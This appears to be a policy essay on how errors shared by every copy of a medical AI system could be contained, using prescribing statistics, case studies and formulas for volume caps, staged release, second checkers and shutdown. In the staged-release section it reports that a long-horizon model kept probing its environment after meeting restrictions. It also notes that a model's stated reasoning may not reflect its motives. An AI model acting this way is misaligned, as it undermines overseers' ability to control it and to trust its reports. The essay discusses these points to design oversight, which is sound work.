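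Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, describe the same problem in hospital staffing. A rule of one nurse to four patients limits each nurse's workload. It also limits the reach of a tired nurse's lapse to four people, and a colleague may catch it at the next handover. An AI system that acts without review at each step could repeat one misjudgment for every patient it serves. It could be more reliable than any nurse and still concentrate the risk. Their editorial presents no data, but they say they would be proved wrong if harmful events were no more clustered in units that use such systems than in similar units without them.

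### Equal amounts of care

An AI system can treat far more patients than one NP, so a fair comparison is with enough NPs to do the same work. Suppose 2,500 NPs each write 20 prescriptions a day and one AI system writes 50,000. If one prescription in 100 is wrong, patients get 500 wrong prescriptions a day in both cases.

The two differ when the errors come from a lasting mistake about one type of patient. Suppose 1,000 of the NPs treat people with failing kidneys, who need a lower dose of a certain drug, and each NP has a 2 percent chance of having learned the wrong dose. Let N be the number of prescribers, p the chance that each one is wrong, and r the correlation between any two prescribers' errors. The correlation is 0 when one prescriber's mistake is no clue to another's, and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of prescribers who are wrong is then

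p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

This follows from scoring each prescriber 1 if wrong and 0 if right. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and any two scores have a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The total's variance is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. The share who are wrong is the total divided by N, so its variance is the total's variance divided by N².

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which shows how far the share typically strays from its average. With p = 0.02 and N = 1,000:

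| Correlation between errors (r) | Average share wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 2% | 4.4 points |
| 0.4 | 2% | 8.9 points |
| 1 | 2% | 14 points |

If the errors are independent, about 20 of the 1,000 NPs have the wrong dose, and the number will rarely fall outside 11 to 29. With 1,000 copies of one AI system, there is a 98 percent chance that none is wrong and a 2 percent chance that all are. Adding prescribers reduces the spread in the share of wrong doses only if their errors are nearly independent. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the number of NPs to 2,000 leaves the standard deviation of that share at 4.4 percentage points.

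Real copies do not quite reach r = 1. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a language model can give inconsistent answers when run repeatedly on identical clinical information. But copies of one model probably come close, because Kelly and colleagues' tests showed that models tend to fail the same few questions again and again.

The harm from each wrong dose depends partly on how many other patients are harmed around the same time. A hospital that can treat 20 extra patients over several months may not cope with 1,000 in a week, and a company's insurance may not cover that many claims.

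Patients also lose the benefit of a second opinion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which employers used AI models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants randomly and independently, 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of those rejected were probably poor candidates for any employer, so shared error explains only part of the gap. But a patient whom one clinic wrongly turns away is in a similar position if the next clinic uses the same model.

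### How many errors happen before someone notices

If physicians review a share s of all prescriptions and recognize a faulty one with probability d when they see it, they catch each faulty prescription with probability s × d. The average number of faulty prescriptions up to and including the first one they catch is 1/(sd), just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. If physicians review one prescription in ten and recognize half the faulty ones they see, the average is 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20.

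That number is the same for one NP and for an AI system that writes 2,500 times as many prescriptions, but the two differ in how long they take to reach 20 and in how many more errors follow before someone corrects the fault. The table assumes a fault that causes errors in 1 percent of prescriptions.

| | One NP | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions a day | 20 | 50,000 |
| Faulty prescriptions a day | 0.2 | 500 |
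| Charts physicians read at one in ten | 2 a day | 5,000 a day |
| Faulty prescriptions up to the first catch | 20 | 20 |
| Average time to the first catch | 100 days | About an hour |
| Further faulty prescriptions in a seven-day delay | 1.4 | 3,500 |

After someone catches the first error, people still have to recognize the pattern, report it, find the cause and stop it. If that takes seven days, one NP makes one or two more errors in that time, while the AI system makes 3,500. Errors also accumulate before anyone reads the charts. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, physicians will eventually review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic is much smaller than the system in this example, but if physicians checked the example system only at the end of each month, it could issue 15,000 faulty prescriptions before they read any charts.

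The figure of 20 is also optimistic, because a physician may correct one chart without suspecting a pattern. If nobody looks further until the third catch, the average rises to 60.

Some faults are also much easier to see than others. Suppose physicians recognize half of all types of fault 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. They still recognize 50 percent on average, but they would need to go through about 11 errors to find an obvious fault and 100 to find a subtle one, an average of 56. Reviewers who share the prescriber's mistaken belief will never find the resulting fault, however many charts they read.

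Having physicians read one chart in ten is also easier to organize for NPs than for an AI system. Physicians would read 5,000 charts a day in either case, but with NPs that is two charts for each of 2,500 people. With the AI system, one company would have to find physicians to read all 5,000. At five minutes a chart, that is about 52 physicians working full time, so the company would have a strong reason to ask for a smaller share of charts to be read.

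Physicians can still find a fault quickly when reviewing a smaller share of charts. If they read only 100 of the AI system's 50,000 charts a day, they would see about one faulty prescription a day and catch the fault in two days on average. But by then, about 1,000 patients would have received a faulty prescription.

### Comparing prescribers who share a model

Health systems and researchers often look for bad prescribing by comparing prescribers with one another, as Lozada and colleagues did for opioids. This works because most prescribers do not share an outlier's habits.

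If every clinic in a state uses the same AI system, and a fault doubles the share of patients who get an opioid from 15 to 30 percent, the average doubles too, so the fault does not make any clinic stand out. A cutoff calculated from the new average would still flag a few clinics, but probably those with unusual patients, such as a cancer clinic, so an investigator would learn nothing about the fault.

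To find an error that every copy makes, the investigator needs a comparison that the system has not affected, such as a published guideline, the clinics' prescribing rates from before they adopted the system, or clinicians who don't use it. That last group shrinks as more clinics adopt the system, so comparisons are most useful early on.

Investigators can also look for contradictions in a system's own answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so investigators can detect the error without an answer key. A clinic could similarly ask its AI system whether a dose is safe for a patient and, separately, whether it is unsafe.

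Checking whether a model contradicts itself finds only some of its mistakes. When two models accepted the same false claim, they also both accepted its true opposite in 30 to 78 percent of cases, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, at least one model was wrong without contradicting itself. A system that has learned the wrong dose for patients with kidney disease will probably also reject the correct dose, so this check would miss the error.

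### Do different models make the same errors?

A clinic could use another company's model to check the first one, or a state could encourage clinics to use several models. Either plan works only if the models make different errors. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave society worse off even when the shared model looks like the best choice to each user.

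Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that different models share many errors, though far fewer than copies of one model would. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

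Models from the same company were more alike, but so were accurate models from different companies. A buyer can't always tell from the names which models are similar. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement that the two were related.

These figures show how alike two models' errors are, but a clinic that uses one model to check another needs to know how often both are wrong at once. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

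p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10 percent of false claims. They would both accept the same 1 percent of false claims if their errors were independent, and the same 10 percent if the models were identical. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2 percent to 3.3 percent. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it more, to 2.0 percent.

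Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations in 15 open models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9 percent, compared with 9.8 percent), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9 percent, compared with 8.4 percent). A clinic choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

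Larger panels of models help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Dividing the number of voters, N, by 1 + (N − 1)r, where r is the average correlation, gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. This is the same factor that widens the spread among prescribers. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes.

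When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli estimated that ten people labeling the same items would provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors. The questions were often ambiguous, so some "errors" were reasonable minority views, but this applies to both people and models.

Majority voting among models did not solve the problem. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Fifteen models voting on Colombian law got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best one alone got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

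Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2 percent), more than twice the 2.3 percent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, Chen's interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

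On a set of graduate science questions, Chen found that all the models failed the same question far more often when they had to write their own answers (12.7 percent of questions) than when they could choose from a list. With 67 models and four choices, at least one will nearly always guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests make it look as if some model knows the answer. A prescriber chooses among hundreds of drugs and doses, which is more like writing an answer.

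Models also shared errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The gap is large, although the people answered different questions, and forecasters who all miss a surprising event will have similar errors without sharing a fault.

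The best opposing evidence comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). On 62 tasks, the errors of Claude and Gemini, the study's two most accurate models, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of less accurate models had an average correlation of 0.90. This contradicts Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models are more alike. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and with 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

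In most of these tests, different models' errors had correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.5. If 1,000 clinics used a wide range of models, the standard deviation in the earlier example would be about 9 points instead of 14, which is still about 20 times what it would be with independent errors.

People may be better than a second model at catching a model's errors, because people and models tend to make mistakes for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with major errors. Language models don't get tired, but they invent facts, and their accuracy can change when someone reorders the same clinical information. However, models learn largely from medical text that people wrote, so they may learn the same bad rules of thumb. The article therefore recommends that each hospital test its clinicians and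 its AI on the same cases to see how often both are wrong.

### Errors that people share

Human prescribers can also share errors, because they attend the same schools, read the same guidelines and meet the same drug company representatives. Currie and colleagues cite research showing that doctors' training, their beliefs about risk and drug companies' marketing all affected opioid prescribing. Their own study suggests that one change in a state's law led many general practitioners to prescribe more.

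Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, admitted to paying two doctors through its speaker program between 2009 and 2017 to get them to prescribe more of its opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty*. A federal court later ordered the company to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties, the department reported in *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*.

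Purdue also paid to reach many more doctors through their software. Practice Fusion sold a system that doctors used to keep patients' records. It asked Purdue for nearly $1 million to add an alert that would increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. Purdue's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. According to the criminal charges in *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), the alert directed doctors' attention to a patient's pain and gave them a list of possible treatments.

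In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The settlement also covered allegations about 13 other alerts that drug companies had sponsored. Practice Fusion had to hire an independent organization to approve any future sponsored alerts.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), the alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019, in software that tens of thousands of doctors' offices used. Laine and Doctor (2020) wrote in STAT that doctors started more than 700,000 pain care plans because of the alert in 2016 and 2017, and that 20 to 33 percent of them involved opioids. That is roughly 140,000 to 230,000 plans, though some of those patients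 would probably have received opioids anyway.

Practice Fusion's alert is close to a shared error in an AI system, since one design reached every office at once. It ran for about three years, much longer than the seven-day delay in the example. But each doctor still decided what to do, and doctors ignored the alert most of the time. If the alerts appeared at a steady rate, doctors started about one care plan for every 200 alerts. If an AI system issued prescriptions itself, with the same advice in its instructions, no doctor would decide whether to follow that advice.

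Done, a telehealth company that charged a monthly fee for online diagnosis and treatment of ADHD, removed most of that filter by pressuring its prescribers. Its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, were responsible for a scheme that illegally distributed more than 37 million pills of the stimulant Adderall, according to the IRS announcement *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026). A jury convicted both in November 2025, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two.

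Done paid clinicians up to $60,000 a month to sign Adderall prescriptions, some at a rate of one every 30 seconds. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not go along. Prescribers received an automatic message when a patient wanted a refill, and some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Brody prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 patients, about 60 each, without examining any of them or reading their records.

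A prescriber who signs a prescription every 30 seconds can issue 960 in an eight-hour day, so about 52 people working at that speed could match the imagined AI system's 50,000 a day. An NP's low volume therefore protects patients only while the NP takes time over each prescription.

Federal prosecutors have also charged the company, Done Global. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* puts the total at over 40 million pills and over $100 million in revenue. The government has yet to prove these allegations against the company.

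Done's prescribing was a deliberate crime, so it is weak evidence of how often honest prescribers make the same mistake. It does show how hard a company has to work to make people act alike. Clinical leaders warned He and Brody that they could face legal consequences, and some prescribers objected. Large pharmacy chains began to block Done's prescriptions, and He then created a second company to get around the blocks. No copy of an AI system would resign, so a company that wanted the system to prescribe more stimulants might only have to change the system's instructions.

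Both cases show that people's errors can have a common cause and that the correlation between prescribers' errors, r, is above 0. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the spread of errors about ten times as wide as it would be if the errors were fully independent. This weakens Park and Newbold's assumption that human errors are largely independent. But people paid or prompted by the same company still acted differently from one another, while copies of one model would mostly act the same way.

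### One correction for every copy

A shared error also has an advantage, because people need to find and fix it only once. Suppose each of the 2,500 NPs has a 2 percent chance of a lasting fault that spoils 1 percent of their prescriptions. The faults are independent, so physicians have to find each one separately. The AI system has the same 2 percent chance of such a fault. As before, physicians read one chart in ten, recognize half the faults they see and take seven days to stop each one.

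| | 2,500 NPs | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 2% for each NP, so about 50 have one | 2% |
| Faulty prescriptions from each fault | 20 + 1.4 = 21.4 | 20 + 3,500 = 3,520 |
| Average total | 1,070 | 70 |
| What usually happens | About 1,070 | None |

On average, the AI system issues about one fifteenth as many faulty prescriptions as the NPs. The seven-day delay adds 70 faulty prescriptions to both averages. The difference comes from discovery, because physicians have to find about 50 separate faults among the NPs and at most one in the AI system. If the AI system were 15 times as likely as an NP to have the fault, the averages would be about equal.

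The earlier formula gave the two equal averages because it compared them before any review. With review, the system whose errors are the same everywhere does better, provided that physicians can recognize the fault and someone acts on their findings. It still has a 2 percent chance of producing 3,520 faulty prescriptions, most of them within about a week.

Errors take longer to correct among clinicians than in an AI system. When the CDC advised clinicians in 2016 to be cautious about high opioid doses, each of them had to read the advice, accept it and change their habits. That same year, an alert in Practice Fusion's health records software began prompting doctors toward opioids. A developer can change an AI system's instructions for all its users in a day, and a good log of its decisions would also identify the patients who had already received the wrong dose.

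A correction may not reach every copy, however. A clinic may still run an old version, or another company may have built its product on the model and changed the instructions. A bad correction also spreads as fast as a good one. If a developer rushed out a fix for the kidney dose and the new version gave everyone the lower dose, it would undertreat all the patients with healthy kidneys, who far outnumber those the original error harmed.

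## Which limits could contain an error that every copy makes?

A volume cap is the most dependable limit on an error that every copy makes, because it works even when nobody knows what the error is. But a cap also keeps a useful system from people who need it. The United States faced that problem when it capped how many patients a clinician could treat with buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction. Staged release, a second checker and a way to stop every copy at once can make a higher cap safe, though each misses some kinds of error.

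### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid that is weaker than drugs such as heroin, blocks their effects, and eases craving and withdrawal. Patients sometimes sell it or give it away, which regulators call diversion. Under the Drug Addiction Treatment Act of 2000, physicians could prescribe it for addiction only after eight hours of training and with a special permission, the "X-waiver," from the Drug Enforcement Administration. Each could treat up to 30 patients at a time. *Barriers and facilitators to prescribing buprenorphine for treating opioid use disorder* describes these terms as a compromise between preventing misuse and widening access to treatment.

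The government then loosened the terms in stages, most of which *At a Crossroads* traces:

| Year | Patients at one time | Training for the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 | 8 hours, physicians only |
| 2006 | 30 in the first year, then 100 | 8 hours |
| 2016 | Up to 275 for eligible physicians | 24 hours for NPs and physician assistants, newly admitted |
| 2021 | Unchanged | None for clinicians with 30 patients or fewer |
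| 2023 | No limit | No waiver needed |

The Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act of 2016 allowed NPs to prescribe buprenorphine but required them to complete three times as much training as physicians. NPs started with a limit of 30 patients. For physicians, the first increase in the limit depended on a year in the program, much as NP independence often depends on hours of practice. According to *Association of Buprenorphine-Waivered Physician Supply With Buprenorphine Treatment Use*, the increase to 275 also came with requirements that patients receive a full range of services meant to reduce misuse and diversion.

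Since January 2023, any clinician who may prescribe Schedule III drugs may prescribe buprenorphine to any number of patients. Everyone who renews a federal registration to prescribe controlled substances must instead complete eight hours of training on addiction, whether or not they treat it.

### What the waiver did to treatment and safety

Much more research covers the supply of treatment than its safety. The best safety evidence on NPs comes from Oregon, where they prescribe independently. Klein, Hartung and Markwardt (2022), in *The impact of CARA mandates on nurse practitioner controlled substance prescribing*, compared 187 NPs who obtained a waiver with 3,134 who did not. They used pharmacy records from 2016, before NPs could apply, and from 2018.

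NPs who obtained waivers were already prescribing more opioids and benzodiazepines than other NPs. By 2018, the number of patients to whom each prescribed both drugs at once had fallen by 1.9 from an average of 4.4, relative to NPs without waivers. But they also wrote 0.56 more opioid prescriptions per patient, relative to the same group. Klein and colleagues suggest that the training may have discouraged the dangerous combination, and that NPs with waivers may have taken on patients who already depended on opioids.

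The study is weak evidence for the training because NPs chose whether to apply, so those who did may have wanted to change their prescribing anyway, and because it left out prescriptions for buprenorphine itself. It provides no evidence for the patient limit, which it did not examine.

The cap seldom affected the typical prescriber. Duncan, Anderman and colleagues (2020), in *Monthly Patient Volumes of Buprenorphine-Waivered Clinicians in the US*, noted that clinicians had historically treated fewer patients than their limits allowed. Schuler, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers*, found that only 8.8 percent of about 109,000 clinicians who prescribed the drug between 2009 and 2018 averaged 30 or more patients a month in any year. The typical prescriber below that line had one. But they also cite a finding that the top 17 percent of prescribers supplied over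 80 percent of the buprenorphine dispensed in 2018. A cap therefore restricts the few prescribers who do most of the treating, and an AI system that prescribed at scale would always be among them.

When the government dropped the training rule for small caseloads in 2021, few additional patients got treatment. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* covers communities in four states. Those in Massachusetts gained about 66 patients, or 1.7 percent, and those in the other three states gained none. Nationally, the number of patients clinicians were allowed to treat kept growing, mainly because clinicians who already had waivers moved up to the 100- and 275-patient limits, according to *Changes in US Clinician Waivers to Prescribe Buprenorphine*. Clinicians treated far fewer patients than they were allowed to.

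Full repeal had a similarly small effect in Massachusetts. Hayes, Cash and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts*, found that the typical monthly number of prescribers rose from 2,668 to about 2,870 in the year after repeal, while the number of patients fell from 37,014 to 35,745. The trend in total prescriptions did not change. The study had no comparison state, so it could not show whether even fewer patients would have been treated if the waiver had stayed. *Community-level determinants of buprenorphine provider availability* describes the gains in treatment since repeal as modest, despite more prescribers.

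By 2023, the cap was probably not the main obstacle to treatment, because it had already risen ninefold and most clinicians never came close to it.

### The cost of withholding a useful drug

Restricting who could prescribe buprenorphine may have led to many more deaths than the cap did. Gui (2025), in *Closing the Opioid Use Disorder Treatment Gap*, compared counties in states that let NPs prescribe independently with counties in states that did not, before and after the 2016 law. Where NPs could prescribe buprenorphine without a physician, pharmacies dispensed 14 percent more of it and opioid deaths fell by 22 percent. Deaths fell by about 30 percent in counties with no specialized opioid treatment program and did not change significantly in other counties.

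The 22 percent is hard to believe. Gui cites an estimate that 87 percent of people who could benefit from medication go without it, so 14 percent more buprenorphine would reach at most another 2 percent. If treatment halves a patient's risk of death, as earlier studies suggest, that would prevent about 1 percent of opioid deaths. The new patients may have been at unusually high risk, or people may have used diverted buprenorphine in place of fentanyl, but those explanations would have to account for a twentyfold gap. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. It also fits *Nurse prescribing practices across the globe for medication-assisted treatment* (Banka-Cullen, Comiskey and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 22 articles and concluded that nurses prescribe such drugs safely and reach rural patients whom others do not. Reviews of this type do not usually grade the quality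 of the studies they include.

Gui also found signs of the harm that the waiver was meant to prevent. The street price of buprenorphine fell, which suggests more diversion, and people did not report less opioid misuse. But deaths fell, so a regulator who had counted only diverted pills would have judged the change a failure. Regulators who cap a medical AI system could make the same mistake, because its logs will show wrong prescriptions but not the patients it never treated.

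### A volume cap for AI systems

Suppose a clinic fears a fault that would spoil a share q of an AI system's decisions, and expects to need L days to find it and stop it. If the system makes V decisions a day, the fault causes q × V × L errors in that time. If the clinic can tolerate H errors, the daily volume should not exceed

H / (qL)

If a fault causes errors in 1 percent of decisions and lasts 7 days, limiting it to 50 errors requires a cap of 50 / (0.01 × 7), or about 714 decisions a day. At 50,000 decisions a day, the same fault would cause 3,500 errors.

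| Feared fault rate (q) | Days to find and stop it (L) | Tolerable errors (H) | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 50 | 714 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 50 | 7,143 |
| 1% | 7 | 5 | 71 |

Finding faults in one day instead of seven raises the cap sevenfold, so a company can increase its volume by paying for faster review. The tolerable number of errors depends on the drug, and might be 50 for an acne cream and 5 for a blood thinner.

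The delay has to include the time before anyone notices the fault. In the previous section's example, physicians read one chart in ten and recognize half the errors in the charts they read, so an average of 20 errors occur by the time they catch one. If the clinic can tolerate 50 errors, only 30 remain for the seven days it takes to correct the fault, and the cap falls from 714 to about 429. If the clinic could tolerate only 20, no cap would be low enough, and physicians would have to read more charts. With a limit of 50 errors, reading every chart would reduce the average to two errors and raise the cap to about 686.

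The formula also works in dollars. Suppose a fault could send 10 percent of an invoice agent's payments to the wrong place, and the company would need five working days to notice. If the company can afford to lose $10,000, it should limit the agent to $20,000 in payments a day.

A cap can also prevent harm from actions that would be harmless one at a time. In March 2026 an automated scheduler at OpenAI made a large batch of queued changes to the company's computers at once. This temporarily reduced the capacity available to run models, and customers had errors and delays for about 30 minutes. A limit on changes per minute would probably have prevented the problem.

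A cap can contain a shared error only if it covers all copies together. The buprenorphine limit applied to each clinician, which made sense because clinicians differ, but a company that reached a per-copy limit could start another copy. Capping each company separately has a similar problem when companies build on the same underlying model. Seven companies capped at 714 prescriptions a day each could together issue about 5,000 a day, and a fault in their shared model would cause 350 errors in a week instead of the 50 from one company.

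If the system has a 2 percent chance of such a fault, as in the earlier example, a cap of 714 prescriptions a day instead of 50,000 prevents about 69 faulty prescriptions on average (2 percent of 3,450). However, it also holds back more than 49,000 prescriptions every day. A cap that low makes sense while a system is new, or where one error could kill, but a regulator who left it in place for years would probably do more harm than good.

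### How much evidence should raise the cap?

An AI system's limit could rise with the number of its decisions that physicians have reviewed and found correct, rather than with time and paperwork, as the buprenorphine limit did.

If the true rate of faulty decisions is p, the chance that n reviewed decisions contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, a clean record rules out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n.

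Putting 3/n in place of q gives the cap that a clean record supports, which is nH/(3L). With H = 50 and L = 7:

| Reviewed cases with no fault | Upper limit on fault rate | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 714 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7,143 |
| 21,000 | 0.014% | 50,000 |

At five minutes a chart, ten physicians could review 21,000 charts in a little over a month. That is a short review for a system that could then write 50,000 prescriptions a day. The buprenorphine rules, by contrast, took 16 years to raise the limit from 30 patients to 275.

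The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognize every fault. If they recognize only half, they need 6,000 cases with no faults found to show a fault rate below 0.1 percent. If they recognize every fault and find one in n cases, the upper limit on the fault rate rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 cases to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

It also assumes that future patients resemble the reviewed ones, so each patient group needs its own count. If 1 percent of patients have failing kidneys, 3,000 reviewed cases will include about 30 of them. Thirty clean cases show only that the fault rate in that group is below about 10 percent. A clinic could meet the 0.1 percent standard overall and still give one kidney patient in ten or twenty the wrong dose. To set a high cap for kidney patients, the clinic would have to review 3,000 of their prescriptions. Until then, it could set a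 lower cap for them. Doctronic's first two stages in Utah cover 1,250 patients in all, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence about any one of its roughly 190 drugs.

The count also starts from zero for each new model version. A company can rebuild much of it by replaying old cases, as with the 3,000 invoices. But a chatbot that asks its questions differently may get different answers from patients, and replaying old conversations can't show that, so some of the new version's cases have to be live.

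### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, waits, and extends it to more users if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of cases the version handles at first, and reviews of those cases provide the evidence for allowing more.

OpenAI reports a clear success with limited access in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It let a limited group of its staff use a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods, and they saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the model kept probing its environment after it ran into restrictions, whereas earlier models tended to stop. OpenAI halted access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored access with restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*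 (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release.

Two OpenAI outages show how the scale of a change affects the damage. In December 2024, OpenAI rolled out new monitoring software across all its computer clusters and disrupted all its services for more than four hours. In July 2025, it made a faulty change to a single cluster. One model returned errors for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search did so for about 35, and engineers quickly reversed the change. The faults were different, so scale may not explain the whole difference between the outages.

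Engineers notice an outage within minutes, but a wrong dose can go unnoticed for weeks. Each stage of a rollout therefore has to last longer than it takes to find a fault. Suppose a company expands the system that writes 50,000 prescriptions a day from 1 percent of patients to 10 percent to everyone on three successive days, and a fault that spoils 1 percent of prescriptions takes seven days to find. By then, patients will have received 2,555 faulty prescriptions. If the company had kept the system at the first stage for that week, they would have received 35.

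Small stages can also miss rare problems. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a first stage of 1,000 patients has a 37 percent chance of including nobody affected. A larger first stage helps, and so does choosing clinics with many kidney patients, pregnant patients or other groups the company worries about most. Neither helps much with harm that takes years to develop.

### A second checker

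A second checker reviews each decision before it takes effect, so it can stop an error that nobody has noticed yet. The checker might be another AI model, a pharmacist or a few lines of ordinary code.

If two models are each wrong 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. The cap in the example would rise from 714 to about 71,000. But different models share many errors. At a correlation of 0.3, toward the lower end of what most of the studies in the previous section measured, both are wrong in about 0.31 percent of cases, and the cap rises only to about 2,300. Those studies mostly used test questions, so the overlap in live prescribing could be larger or smaller.

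Even 2,300 is an average over many possible faults, and the second model either shares a particular fault or does not. If both models learned the same wrong kidney dose from the same textbooks, the second will approve every prescription that uses it.

Simple code can do less than a model but is less likely to share its mistakes. For example, a rule can block doses above a set limit for anyone whose kidney test result is below a set value. If the dose limit is correct and the test result is on file, the rule will catch every such overdose, but no other kind of error. For the most dangerous drugs, a few such rules are probably more useful than a second model.

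Checkers also block good decisions. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of 50,000 daily prescriptions, people have to review 2,500 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, that takes more than 200 hours.

Monitoring also takes computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that figure for OpenAI's own research, along with a warning from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. A checker that relies on the first model's explanation can therefore be misled. It is safer for the checker to form its own view from the patient's record and the proposed prescription.

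### Stopping every copy

A board of nursing that receives a complaint about an NP normally investigates, notifies the nurse and offers a hearing, which can take months. Many boards can suspend a license before the hearing if patients are in immediate danger, but someone still has to gather the evidence first, and the suspension stops only one prescriber.

A company can stop an AI system much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models at work in the company's research, including training and evaluation, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own and applies to its research computers, not to a product that thousands of clinics use.

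At 50,000 prescriptions a day, a system issues about 20 in 35 seconds, and with a 1 percent fault rate, probably none of them would be faulty. If stopping it took an hour, the system would make about 20 errors in that time. It would make 3,500 more in the seven days that people spend finding the cause and deciding what to do. Once a stop takes less than an hour, making it faster prevents few errors, and the company should work on speeding up the decision instead.

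It can do that by agreeing on a trigger in advance. For example, the system could drop to the supervised tier as soon as reviewers find three faulty prescriptions of the same kind. In the earlier example, reviewers would find the third after about 60 errors, or roughly three hours if they read charts as they came in. The company would then look for the cause while physicians checked every prescription. The trigger has to allow for the normal error rate, or it will go off every day.

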